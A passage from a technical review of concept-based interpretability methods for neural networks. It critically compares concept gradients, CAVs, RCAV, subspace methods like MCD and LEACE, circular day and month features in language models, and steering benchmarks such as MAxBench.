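The preprint includes a synthetic test with known derivatives. Bai and colleagues defined two concepts, c₀ = sin(0.5388x₀) and c₁ = sin(0.9198x₁), for inputs between −1.65 and 1.65. The target was y = 0.3633c₀ + 0.2271c₁, so the correct scores are 0.3633 and 0.2271 for every input. They trained a network with four hidden layers to predict y from x₀ and x₁, and two more networks of the same depth to predict the concepts.

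CG had a mean squared error of 0.0036. CAVs in the first three hidden layers had errors of 0.0564, 0.0347 and 0.0663, so even the best CAV had almost ten times the error of CG.

The comparison is less fair to CAVs than it looks. A CAV has length one, so its sensitivity is not in units of output per unit of concept, and it could point in the right direction everywhere and still have a large error. Each concept also depends on just one input, so at the input layer its gradient changes only in length, not direction. The test mostly shows that CG gets the size of the effect roughly right. But guessing the average of the two correct scores, 0.295, for both concepts would give an error of about 0.0046, not much worse than CG's. The published version leaves out the experiment.

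### Bird attributes in two versions of the paper

The main test uses the CUB bird photographs. Bai and colleagues ranked the 112 attributes by their scores for the image's species and compared the top of the ranking with the attributes people had assigned to the bird. Recall@30 is roughly the share of the bird's labelled attributes that appear among the top 30. Most birds have 30 to 40 labelled attributes, so a random ranking would have a recall@30 of about 0.3.

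| Network | CAV → CG, preprint | CAV → CG per image, published | CAV → CG per species, published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.73 → 0.98 | 0.56 → 0.61 | 0.62 → 0.79 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.61 → 0.98 | 0.56 → 0.63 | 0.59 → 0.83 |
| VGG16 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.53 → 0.64 | 0.63 → 0.87 |

*Recall@30 at the best layer for each method, from Bai and colleagues. The scores per species use the share of images with a positive sensitivity.*

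In the preprint's introduction, CG's lead over the best CAV is 6%, but in the preprint's own table it is 25 to 36 percentage points. In the published introduction, the leads are 7.9% per image and 21.7% per species. These match the new tables if they are percentage points averaged over the three networks.

Bai and colleagues do not explain why CG's recall for individual images fell from 0.98 to about 0.6. The most likely reason is a change of labels. The preprint used the majority-vote labels. The published version takes a vote within each species only when it computes the scores per species. That vote would be unnecessary if the photographs of a species already shared their labels, although an appendix still describes shared labels. The accuracy of q in the main results is now about 79%. A concept function that only recognises the species would reach about the same accuracy, given the 82%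 agreement that Saralajew and colleagues found between the two sets of labels.

If this explanation is right, the 0.98 measures how well CG recovers a species' standard list of attributes, and the lower figures measure how well it recovers what people saw in a particular photograph. CG still beats CAVs in all three networks under both sets of labels, but its advantage for single images is modest.

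Scoring the attributes jointly did little better than chance. Recall@30 on Inception-v3 was 0.31 in the preprint and 0.35 per image in the published version. The scores are probably unstable because the 112 attributes are related, as in the two-concept example.

Several other choices made little difference:

- Replacing CG with an unnormalised dot product, a dot product with only q's gradient scaled to length one, or a cosine changed recall@30 per image by about one percentage point at most. The scores per species were identical, as they had to be, since all four formulas have the same sign.
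- Making q deeper by repeating blocks of a ResNet up to four times did not improve its accuracy. Recall@30 fell by one or two points per image and rose by one to three per species.
- Averaging CG over eight slightly noisy copies of each representation helped marginally in early layers, but not consistently enough to justify the extra computation.

### Recall measures presence

Like the comparison of TCAR scores with human labels, recall@30 tests whether a method finds the concepts that are present, not the ones that influence the output. A user could get high recall by ignoring the head and ranking the concepts by the output of q. If a network recognised crows only by their beaks, beak shape should get a high score and wing colour a low one, but the benchmark would penalise the low score because crows have black wings. Recall@30 also ignores concepts that influence the output through their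 absence.

With voted labels, CG could have perfect recall when the network has no separate representation of any attribute. Suppose the outputs for the 200 species have gradients of equal length at right angles to each other, and 40 species have black wings. The sum of those 40 outputs can serve as a concept function for "black wings", since it is high for exactly those species. Its concept gradient is 1/40 for each of the 40 and zero for the other 160. If q has this form for every attribute, the labelled attributes of each species will rank above the rest, although q encodes only which species have each attribute.

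A qualitative test on animal photographs has the same limitation. Bai and colleagues listed the ten highest-scoring concepts for each of a random set of images from Animals with Attributes 2, a dataset with 50 kinds of animal, and found no contradictions, such as a furry whale. That is reassuring about q, but a classifier that only detected the concepts would also pass.

In the published version, Bai and colleagues object that the dot product behind CAV scores captures correlation rather than causation, and they present CG as a remedy. But for a linear concept, CG is the CAV sensitivity divided by a positive constant, so it is no more causal than the CAV sensitivity. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes a causal measure, the causal concept effect, which is the change in the output when someone intervenes on the concept itself. If "cat" and a colour often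 occur together in the data, their vectors may be close, and the TCAV score for "cat" may reflect an effect of the colour. The gradient of a nonlinear q can mix up the two concepts in the same way.

*CEBaB* (2022) compares explanation methods for language models, including TCAV sensitivities, with the measured differences between a model's predicted probabilities with and without a change in the concept. Bai and colleagues report no such comparison for CG.

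### Does the fine-tuned function describe the original network?

Bai and colleagues also tested concept functions that had less in common with the target network. Networks with different architectures share only the input layer, so these tests compute CG with respect to pixels. The published version repeats the preprint's numbers for these tests, so the numbers can be compared with the preprint's 0.98 but not with the revised results.

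| Target network | q from Inception-v3 | q from ResNet-50 | q from VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | **0.87** | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.62 | **0.93** | 0.55 |
| VGG16 | 0.53 | 0.61 | **0.95** |

*Recall@30 at the input layer, from Bai and colleagues. Bold figures are for a q with the same architecture as the target.*

They also kept the Inception-v3 architecture but started q from weights trained on ImageNet instead of the target network's weights. Recall fell from 0.87 to 0.58, while q's accuracy fell only from 97% to 92%. Bai and colleagues attribute the lower recall to the lower accuracy. That may be part of the explanation, but a 29-point drop in recall is large for a five-point drop in accuracy. With 92% accuracy, q also had lower recall than the best CAV in the preprint, which reached 0.73.

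Their other explanation is more likely, that two networks can predict the same concept from different pixels or patterns. If the concept function recognises black wings from different features than the target network does, its gradient gives little information about how the target network recognises crows. In that case, fine-tuning from the target network is essential, because it makes q more likely to use the same features.

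But the dependence on starting weights also makes high recall harder to interpret. A fine-tuned q inherits features that the target network learned for telling species apart. Its gradient may then align with a species output, producing high recall, because both use these features, even if the network doesn't compute the attribute as a step in predicting the species. The sum of 40 species outputs is an extreme case.

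How well CG describes the original network therefore depends on the layer where fine-tuning starts. The class gradient always comes from the original network, but the gradient of q also depends on the newly trained layers. If only the last layer is new, q can only combine features that the network already has, whereas if every layer is new, the two networks share only their starting point. Equally accurate concept functions can give different scores, so a user should at least train q more than once and report how much CG varies.

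### Predicting death after a heart attack

Bai and colleagues also applied CG to records of 1,700 patients hospitalized with a heart attack (myocardial infarction). The target network uses 112 measurements and items of medical history to predict death. The concepts are 11 complications, and the concept functions predict them from the same 112 inputs. Bai and colleagues averaged the CG scores and the CAV sensitivities over patients and compared both with statements from the medical literature.

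| Complication | CG | CAV | Risk of death according to the cited literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another heart attack | 3.47 | 2.55 | Causes the most deaths among patients with a weakened left ventricle |
| Chronic heart failure | 3.27 | −1.26 | About 40% a year in severe cases |
| Atrial fibrillation | 2.29 | 1.11 | 1.5 times as high in men, 1.9 times in women |
| Rupture of the heart muscle | 1.62 | 6.52 | Usually fatal |
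| Dressler syndrome | 0.32 | −2.85 | Prognosis quite good |
| Angina after the heart attack | −1.40 | −2.85 | Only weakly associated with death from heart disease |

*Six of the 11 complications, from Bai and colleagues.*

CG does clearly better on chronic heart failure, where the CAV score has the wrong sign judged against the literature. But CAVs rank rupture of the heart muscle first, which fits its description as "usually fatal", while CG ranks it fourth, below atrial fibrillation. The literature also measures risk differently for different complications, so it doesn't provide a ranking to compare with the scores.

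The literature describes patients, and the network may have learned something different from a small dataset. The network never receives the complications as inputs. A high CG means that changing a patient's admission data so that q predicts more heart failure also raises the predicted risk of death. This may happen only because the two predictions share risk factors, such as age. The case shows that CG works on tables of medical data and mostly gives plausible results, but it does not show that the network reasons about complications.

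### Finite steps along a concept direction

Bai and colleagues note that gradients describe small changes and that larger ones require interventions. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, had already replaced the gradient of the head with a finite step. Their method, robust concept activation vectors (RCAV), keeps a linear CAV of length one, adds a multiple of it to the representation, and runs the head again:

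s_k(x) = p_k(h + αv) − p_k(h).

Here p_k is the probability that the head assigns to class k, and α is the step size, which they usually set to 10. The concept is still linear, but the head can now be nonlinear. CG instead uses a nonlinear concept and approximates the head linearly at each point.

Pfau and colleagues tested RCAV against measured effects. They raised the contrast of cancerous tissue in microscope images of lymph nodes and trained an Inception-v3 to detect cancer, so that the network could use contrast as a cue. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and measured how much the network's prediction changed. For pairs of images, RCAV correctly identified which image's prediction was more sensitive to contrast 92% of the time, compared with 45% for TCAV sensitivities and 50% for guessing. In a second test, with textures pasted onto pictures of clothes, RCAV was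 correct 64% of the time and TCAV 53%.

This is a much better test of influence than recall@30 because it compares each method's answer with what the network does when the concept changes. The 45% is TCAV's worst result, though, from the earliest of four layers. In the other three, TCAV was right 68% to 70% of the time, compared with 83% to 91% for RCAV.

Pfau and colleagues conclude that TCAV failed because a gradient is too crude an approximation, even for small changes, but their data on step size suggest another cause.

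| Step size α | Average change in probability | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00002 | 81% |
| 1 | 0.0002 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.002 | 94% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 91% |

*Contrast test in the earliest layer, from Pfau and colleagues.*

The average change grows in proportion to the step up to a step of 10, so the head seems close to linear over that range. With a step of 0.1, RCAV is nearly a gradient, and it still orders 81% of pairs correctly. Larger steps help somewhat, but most of the advantage over TCAV must come from something else, possibly the unit of measurement. RCAV, like the contrast test, measures changes in probability, which are tiny when the network is already certain. Pfau and colleagues describe the TCAV score in their comparison as a cosine similarity, which discards the length of the gradient and so cannot show that some images are less sensitive than others.

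RCAV also reduced false positives. Pfau and colleagues tested several layers of an ImageNet classifier on pairs of concepts and classes that should be unrelated, such as texture and "great white shark". TCAV gave a significant effect in every layer, and RCAV gave none after correction for multiple tests. Much of this improvement comes from the significance test. RCAV compares a concept's score with scores from shuffled labels, whereas TCAV uses a t-test. With the t-test, RCAV's false positive rate for texture and sharks was 93%. With the shuffling test and no correction, the rate was 13% for RCAV and 60% for TCAV, so the finite step or the change of unit also helped.

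Like TCAV, RCAV scores a concept for a whole class by counting how often the change is positive, so a concept with a tiny but consistent effect can get the maximum score. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) gives this as one possible reason why seemingly irrelevant concepts scored above 0.99 in its scene classifiers. *Why Fake?* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors, uses RCAV scores only to select candidate concepts, then checks whether adding or removing them in the representation flips the prediction.

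*Best of both worlds* (2021) combines TCAV with Integrated Gradients, an approach between using a gradient and using a single finite step. This gives scores for individual inputs, but the scores depend on the choice of baseline.

A finite step along a fixed v still assumes that the concept has one direction. Pfau and colleagues found that textures changed the representation in different directions for different images, and suggest that this explains RCAV's weaker results on clothes. One remedy is to step along the gradient of a nonlinear q. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) does this to control language models rather than explain them. Its method, K-Steering, trains a classifier on a layer's activations and moves those activations one gradient step towards the desired labels. A separate classifier, trained on held-out data and never used to compute the steps, then checks the model's final layer.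 This guards against steps that only fool the classifier used to compute them.

With a nonlinear concept predictor, following the gradient may never reach the concept. From the lion at (1, −1), the gradient of h₁h₂ points toward the origin. The product rises from −1 to 0 at the origin, then falls back to −1 at the cow if the step continues in the same direction. No step along this line produces a striped animal, although CG is well defined at the lion.

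Butt and colleagues avoid this by fitting a curve through the stages of a concept, which they use to steer image generators. For a representation on the curve, following the curve amounts to choosing a different local inverse, with a nonzero u wherever the curve's direction departs from the gradient of the function that maps a representation to its position on the curve. The fitted curve stays closer to the examples than the smallest change does, which can lead to representations that no real input produces. But any other attribute that changes along the curve, such as the snow that comes with winter, then counts as part of the concept.

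## Concepts as linear subspaces of several dimensions

Subspace methods represent a concept by a linear subspace of one or more dimensions, whereas concept regions and concept gradients let the concept's boundary curve. Projecting a representation h onto the subspace gives one number per dimension, while a single concept vector v gives only v · h.

The extra numbers help when a concept's examples differ. Suppose a layer represents red shirts by vectors near (1, 0, 0) and blue shirts by vectors near (0, 1, 0), and uses the third coordinate for something else. A CAV along (1, 1, 0) can detect both kinds of shirt but gives them about the same value. The plane of the first two coordinates also captures both kinds, and red and blue shirts have different coordinates in it.

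A subspace does not determine which of its points show the concept, though. If the first two of 2,048 coordinates encode the four animals and the rest contain noise, restricting a classifier to the plane of the first two stops it from fitting the noise, but it still needs a nonlinear rule, such as the sign of h₁h₂, to recognise stripes. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) likewise allows for concepts that lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace without being linearly separable.

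### Finding subspaces without labels

Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022) proposed treating subspaces as concepts for image classifiers in *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*. They developed the idea further in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*. Both methods search for structure in the representations of images the user supplies, often from a single class, and don't need a concept set. The user then works out what each concept means from example images.

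A convolutional layer produces a grid of positions with a separate feature vector at each. MCD collects these vectors from many images and groups them by sparse subspace clustering, which expresses each vector as a weighted sum of as few of the others as possible. Vectors in the same subspace can be built from one another, so the weights indicate which ones belong together. Spectral clustering then treats the weights as links and divides the vectors into groups that are strongly linked within and only weakly linked to each other. The grouping doesn't depend on the distance between vectors. For example, (1, 1, 0) and (5, 5, 0) are far apart, but they belong to the same subspace because each is a multiple of the other.

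Principal component analysis (PCA) then gives each group a basis made of the directions in which its points vary most. A heuristic estimates how many directions each group needs, so concepts can have different numbers of dimensions. The directions at right angles to all the concepts form a leftover subspace.

### Splitting the class output into contributions

MCD measures a concept's influence at the last hidden layer, where the output for class k is w_k · h plus a constant. Here h is the layer's activation vector and w_k is the head's weight vector for class k. MCD splits h into a sum of parts, one from each concept and one from the leftover subspace. A concept's contribution is the dot product of w_k with that concept's part of h.

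For example, let h = (2, 1, 1) and w_k = (1, −1, 2). Concept C₁ is the plane spanned by the first two axes, and concept C₂ is the line spanned by (0, 1, 1).

| Concept | Part of h | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| C₁ | (2, 0, 0) | 2 |
| C₂ | (0, 1, 1) | −1 + 2 = 1 |
| Total | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

Only C₂ can supply the third coordinate, so the part of h in C₂ must be (0, 1, 1), which leaves (2, 0, 0) for C₁. Projecting h orthogonally onto C₁ and C₂ would give (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), which add up to (2, 2, 1) instead of h, and the contributions would add up to 2 instead of 3.

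The contributions would add up to the class output, 3, for any subspaces that allow a unique split, including random ones. This agreement does not by itself guarantee that the concepts reflect the model's reasoning, although *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* calls it a completeness relation and presents it as such a guarantee. A concept's contribution also depends on which other concepts are in the list. If C₂ were the third axis, the parts would be (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the contributions would be 1 and 2.

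The split is unique only if the subspaces are jointly independent, meaning that no nonzero vector in one of them is a sum of vectors from the others. The paper assumes only the weaker condition that they are pairwise disjoint, meaning that any two share only the origin. For example, the lines from the origin through (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are pairwise disjoint, but the vector (1, 1) can be assigned entirely to the third line or split between the first two. With w_k = (1, −1), the three lines contribute 0, 0 and 0 in the first case and 1, −1 and 0 in the second.

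The concept subspaces were probably jointly independent in the paper's main experiments, which used about five concepts of 44 dimensions each in a 2,048-dimensional space. But nearly dependent subspaces can produce large parts with opposite signs, as closely related concepts do in joint concept gradients.

MCD also measures a concept's presence and influence separately. An activation map shows where the concept is present, based on the length of the part of each position's feature vector that lies in the concept's subspace. A relevance heatmap shows how much the concept contributes to the class output at each position. In a picture of a police van, the leftover subspace was slightly active but lowered the class output. Over the test images, the positive part of the heatmaps had an average correlation of 0.45 with the activation maps.

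Contributions depend on how much of the concept is in h, so they vary between images even at the last hidden layer, where CAV sensitivities are constant. But the method is exact only if everything after the layer is linear, such as averaging over positions followed by a linear head. If the head squared its input, parts of 2 and 1 would give 4 and 1 separately but 9 together. For earlier layers, the team suggests approximating the head with a linear function, which would make the method approximate.

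### The completeness score

To decide how many concepts to use, the team defines a completeness score for each class:

η = 1 − ‖w_⊥‖² / ‖w_k‖²,

where w_⊥ is the part of w_k in the leftover subspace. In the example, C₁ and C₂ together fill the whole space, so η = 1. With C₁ alone, w_⊥ is (0, 0, 2) and η = 1 − 4/6 = 1/3.

The score describes the weights, not the output for a particular image. If h were (2, 0, 0), C₁ would account for the entire output, although its score is only 1/3. The score also depends only on the space that all the concepts span together, not on how the method divides that space. A single line along w_k therefore has a perfect score, even though a user learns nothing from it about what makes up the class output.

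In the main experiment, the team added concepts until η reached 0.5. They used ten ImageNet classes, including airliner, zebra and police van, and a ResNet-50 trained with an updated procedure.

| Method | Dimensions per concept | Concepts needed | Total dimensions | Distance between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse subspace clustering | 44.2 | 4.8 | about 212 | 1.19 |
| The same, made orthogonal | 44.2 | 4.8 | about 212 | 1.57 |
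| k-means clustering | 74.7 | 2.7 | about 202 | 0.83 |
| PCA without clustering | 1 | 146.7 | about 147 | 1.57 |

*Averages over ten classes from *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*. The total is the product of the two columns before it. The distance is an average angle in radians, so 1.57 is a right angle.*

The paper emphasises that PCA needs about 30 times as many concepts as sparse subspace clustering to reach the same score, but this comparison counts a 44-dimensional subspace as one concept. PCA needs fewer dimensions in total, so the subspaces don't capture more of the weights per dimension. They do give the user five things to interpret instead of 147, which is an advantage if each is coherent.

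On average, 212 random dimensions out of 2,048 would score about 0.10, so the discovered subspaces capture much more of the weights than chance. How much they capture depends heavily on how the network was trained. With five concepts for "beach wagon", a ResNet-50 scored 0.89 with the original training but only 0.49 with the updated training. A Swin transformer scored 0.84.

### Removing concepts from images

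The team also tested whether the network's accuracy depends on the concepts. They divided each image into regions by assigning each position to its most active concept. They then removed the regions one at a time, starting with the region of the concept that contributed most, and filled the gaps by inpainting, which extends the surrounding picture into the hole. If accuracy depends on the concepts, it should fall quickly as the share of removed pixels grows.

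A single concept that covered the whole object would make accuracy fall most steeply, so a steep fall alone isn't enough to show that a method found good concepts. The two orthogonal methods came close to this case. Accuracy stopped falling after their first concept was removed, so the remaining concepts seemed to add nothing. Among the other methods, accuracy fell fastest with sparse subspace clustering. K-means and ACE, an older method that cuts images into segments and clusters them into single-vector concepts, came next.

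Requiring concepts to be orthogonal can hide one of them. Suppose a dog's head has the direction (1, 0) and its fur has the similar direction (0.8, 0.6). A patch of fur then belongs entirely to "fur". Making the second concept orthogonal to the first changes its direction to (0, 1). The same patch now has a component of 0.8 along "head" and 0.6 along "fur", so the method assigns it to "head". Related parts of an object need not be orthogonal in the network, and a method that makes them orthogonal can merge them. The completeness score doesn't reveal the problem, because the two concepts span the same plane either way.

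The comparison with ACE is less informative because ACE ranks its concepts once for the whole class, by TCAV score, while MCD ranks them separately for each image. A worse ranking could therefore explain ACE's slower fall even if its concepts were as good as MCD's.

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) objects to deletion tests in general. Kumar and Ahuja argue that it is unclear how to delete a concept completely without affecting others, and that a network may behave unpredictably on altered inputs. Inpainting makes the altered images more realistic, but it still removes everything in a region, not just the contents of one subspace. Kumar and Ahuja instead compare the network's outputs for all classes with outputs computed by a simple linear formula from the concepts and their importance scores. They also propose a check that replaces the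 concepts with random ones, which should make an explanation less faithful. MCD's completeness relation would fail this check, because random subspaces satisfy it too.

### Are the extra dimensions necessary?

In the 2022 precursor, Vielhaben and colleagues compared subspaces with single directions more directly. They applied sparse subspace clustering and plain PCA to the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 image classifier. They chose the class "basketball" because its images vary a lot, and "golden retriever" because its images are more alike.

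For basketball, the subspaces corresponded to shirts, heads, the ball, and the floor and walls of the gym. The PCA concepts were less coherent. None corresponded to the ball, and shirts of different colours needed separate directions. PCA did better on golden retrievers, although it split the nose into two concepts. This is consistent with extra dimensions helping with varied concepts, but the evidence is judgements about a few classes of images.

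In an appendix, Vielhaben and colleagues reduced each discovered subspace to its first principal component. They concluded that single directions can be useful if they come from the right clusters. So part of the advantage over PCA comes from the clustering, not the number of dimensions. The MCD comparison doesn't separate these two effects either, because its only one-dimensional methods, PCA and ACE, also differ from MCD in how they find concepts.

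The number of concepts can also change the conclusions. With five concepts for "police van", Vielhaben and colleagues found one for emergency lights in a ResNet-50 but not in VGG16, and took this as a hint that the two networks use different strategies. Their appendix shows that the emergency-lights concept also appears in VGG16 when they look for more than five concepts.

Concepts represented as subspaces can be compared by the angles between them. Vielhaben and colleagues found 20 concepts in four classes of vehicle and in the four classes combined. The subspaces for wheels were close to each other and far from those for backgrounds, and a wheel subspace from one class could be used to locate wheels in images of another class. This is good evidence that the method finds reusable structure in the layer, though not that the network relies on that structure.

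### Estimating a subspace from labels

A user who has labels for a concept's values can estimate its subspace directly. Naowarat and colleagues compare five ways to do this and four ways to judge the result. Retention is how accurately a classifier can predict the concept from inside the subspace, and leakage is how accurately one can predict it from what remains outside. Purity and interference are the error rates when predicting a second concept from inside and outside the subspace, respectively. A good subspace has high retention and purity and low leakage and interference.

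The five estimators differ mainly in whether they look for directions that predict the concept or directions in which the concept changes the representation:

- Multinomial logistic regression uses the weights of a linear classifier with several classes.
- Linear discriminant analysis looks for directions in which the classes differ a lot compared with the variation inside each class.
- Centroid PCA uses the space spanned by the class means.
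- The covariance method uses the covariance between the representation and the labels, which depends on how far each class mean is from the overall mean.
- LEACE, a method for erasing concepts, does the same after whitening, which rescales the representation so that every direction has equal variance.

The earlier lighting example shows how these choices affect the result. In that example, h₁ was the concept plus the lighting, and h₂ was the lighting alone. We assume the lighting doesn't depend on the concept.

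| Estimator | Inside the subspace | Outside the subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights, (1, −1) | concept | concept + 2 × lighting |
| Class means, (1, 0) | concept + lighting | lighting |
| LEACE | concept | lighting |

The classifier's direction has perfect retention but leaks, because the concept is still partly readable from h₁ + h₂. The direction between the class means doesn't leak, but lighting makes the concept harder to read along it. LEACE avoids both problems by measuring the concept as h₁ − h₂ and subtracting that amount along (1, 0). Like MCD, it uses an oblique split instead of an orthogonal projection.

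Naowarat and colleagues found much the same pattern in real networks. They applied logistic regression and LEACE to short biographies encoded by BERT, a language model, with gender and 28 professions as the concepts. Both subspaces had about the same retention as the full representation, but only LEACE's had little leakage. More than one subspace can therefore predict a concept well, and the shape of any one of them, such as which professions are close together, may reflect the choice of estimator.

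In their second experiment, Naowarat and colleagues used HuBERT, a speech model, with 39 speech sounds and 40 speakers. LEACE did best overall, while the two classifier-based methods had the best retention but very high leakage. The best estimators contained the speech sounds well, but none contained the speakers. LEACE guarantees zero leakage only on the data used to fit it, and the test speakers were different from those used to find the subspace. When the researchers used the same speakers for both, LEACE's results were nearly perfect.

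Fitting the 40-dimensional speaker subspace to 1,172 speakers instead of 40 helped only slightly. With more dimensions, up to 700, the subspace contained the speakers better but also contained more information about speech sounds. A subspace that works well for the values in a concept set may therefore work poorly for the concept in general. All four measures also use linear classifiers and leave out the network's head, so they measure only the presence of information that a linear classifier can detect.

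### Days and months on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) give evidence that some concepts need more than one dimension. They call a multidimensional feature reducible if a rotation and a shift can split it into simpler features that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, a "location" feature can be split into latitude and longitude, which are roughly independent. A feature whose values lie on a unit circle centered at the origin can't be split this way, because its coordinates depend on each other (if the first is 1, the second must be 0) and rotating the axes doesn't remove the dependence.

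Engels and colleagues searched for such features with sparse autoencoders, which approximate each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A circle needs many overlapping dictionary directions, so they clustered similar directions, rebuilt the representations from one cluster at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, they found days of the week, months, and years of the 20th century arranged in order around circles. Of 1,000 clusters, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score for irreducibility. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples and could not say whether the method missed others or few exist.

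When the days of the week lie on a circle, projecting them onto Monday's direction gives Tuesday and Sunday the same value, whereas the plane containing the circle distinguishes all seven days. A straight line in that plane can separate Monday from the other six days. But, as on the parabola, no line can separate alternating values, such as Monday, Wednesday and Friday, from the rest. Detecting whether a word is a day might also require a curved boundary if other words fall near the centre. In GPT-2 a flat boundary may be enough, because a third dimension represents intensity and turns the circle into a cone.

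To test whether the circles affect models' answers, Engels and colleagues asked questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 questions about days correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. Of the 144 questions about months, they answered 125 and 143 correctly. Engels and colleagues then moved the representation of the starting day or month to another point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire layer. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days, so having the circle isn't enough to do the task.

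The circle can influence the model's answer even if the model doesn't use it to do the arithmetic. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B represents months in a circle but adds them as ordinary numbers. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The features it uses for the sum repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, not every 12. This is compatible with the interventions if the model uses the circle only to identify the starting month.

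Positions between the days also seem to be less meaningful than the circle suggests. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the representation towards Sunday and "very late" moves it towards Tuesday, which they took as a sign that the model represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

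Gupta and colleagues also moved the representation up to halfway to the next day in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same length at right angles to the circle, in the direction that distinguishes early from late, changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day, but mostly outside the plane that contains the days.

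When a sentence was uncertain about the day, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", its representation moved inwards along the line from the centre to one of the two days, not around the circle, so these sentences didn't fill the gaps between days either. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days form seven separate "spokes", but they point out that weekdays are a discrete concept, so the result may not apply to continuous ones such as colour. For weekdays, the plane seems to be a better description than the curve drawn through it, and seven small regions may be better still.

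### The importance of the centre

*MAxBench* compares ten methods by scoring the text that language models write when steered with the representations each method recovers. It covers six concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years) and four models. For each method, it draws random points from the recovered representation and mixes them into a layer while the model answers an unrelated prompt. Another language model then judges whether the text expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the prompt. A diversity score measures how much of the concept the texts cover, so a representation of "animals" that produces only text about dogs gets a low diversity score. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these four scores and ranges from 0 to 2.

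| Source of the points | Concept | Diversity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, from group means | 0.63 | 1.42 | 1.04 |
| One direction, trained for steering | 0.34 | 1.14 | 0.68 |
| Random points around the concept's mean | 1.12 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| Affine subspaces, five methods | 1.50–1.64 | 1.49–1.55 | 1.54–1.59 |
| No steering, concept named in the prompt | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

*Average scores for Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, from *MAxBench*.*

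Affine subspaces clearly beat single directions, more because of where they are centred than because of their extra dimensions. They pass through the mean of the concept's examples, while the single directions pass through the origin. When *MAxBench* moved the subspaces back to the origin, their scores fell in all four models. Varying the number of dimensions of the affine subspaces from 1 to 16 made little difference for Gemma 3 1B.

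PCA on examples of animals finds the directions in which animals differ from one another. Their mean captures what they have in common, and a subspace through the origin may leave it out. In Gemma 3 1B, random points around the mean produced most of the effect without any basis. They did much worse in the other three models, so the directions matter there as well as the mean.

For days of the week, *MAxBench* also tested a smooth closed curve through the means of the seven days.

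| Source of the points | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single direction | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.73 |
| Best affine subspace | 1.84 | 1.81 | 1.72 |
| Curve through all seven days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Curve with some days left out | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| No steering, concept named in the prompt | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

*Overall scores for days of the week, from *MAxBench*.*

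The curve worked clearly better than the best affine subspace in Gemma, equally well in Qwen and worse in Llama. It also requires values that have an order, so it can't represent animals or countries. For the concept of days, replacing one direction with a flat subspace improved results greatly in all three models, while adding curvature improved them slightly in one. Asking the model to mention the concept worked better than any subspace in all three models.

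*MAxBench* tests influence by changing the layer and checking what the model writes. But it tests only one layer per model, and it measures whether inserted points can make the model write about animals, not whether the model uses the same subspace when it reads about them. The representations come from the word just before an animal's name, so their mean may include a general prediction that a noun comes next as well as the animal concept.

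## Concepts as collections of vectors or local regions

The seven spokes for the days of the week are an example of a concept with several parts. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) notes that a single vector works only if a concept is homogeneous, meaning that one vector can capture most of its meaning. It adds that researchers have examined this assumption less often than linear separability. Several newer methods instead represent a concept with many vectors or many local regions, for different reasons.

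### One vector per image

Net2Vec, an older method, fits a single vector that separates a concept such as "car" from the background across all the training images. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) fit a separate vector to each image. They argue that a vector trained on even 50 to 100 images averages out the smaller variants of a concept.

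The user supplies an image and a mask that marks the pixels showing the concept. At the chosen layer, each position i in the image has a representation hᵢ. Training fits a vector v to make σ(v · hᵢ), where σ is the sigmoid function, close to 1 where the mask marks the concept and close to 0 elsewhere. The user then clusters the vectors from many images, and the average of each cluster represents one variant of the concept.

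Mikriukov and colleagues found that the vectors for "car" split into groups for near, middle and far cars in two object detectors, networks trained to locate objects in a scene. In four image classifiers, they found groups only for near and middle cars. They suggest that the classifiers miss distant cars because their training photographs mostly show a single large object and their deep layers have low resolution. The researchers chose by hand where to cut the hierarchy of clusters, so the number of groups also depends on the user.

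Vectors for different concepts often ended up in the same cluster. With 19 object classes from MS COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, the most common concept in a cluster accounted for only 22% to 61% of its vectors on average, depending on the network and layer. Cars, trucks and buses were hard to tell apart, partly because some vehicles had two conflicting labels and partly because "truck" covers everything from vans to semi-trailers. Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that even a concept activation region is too simple, because it has a sharp boundary while concepts overlap.

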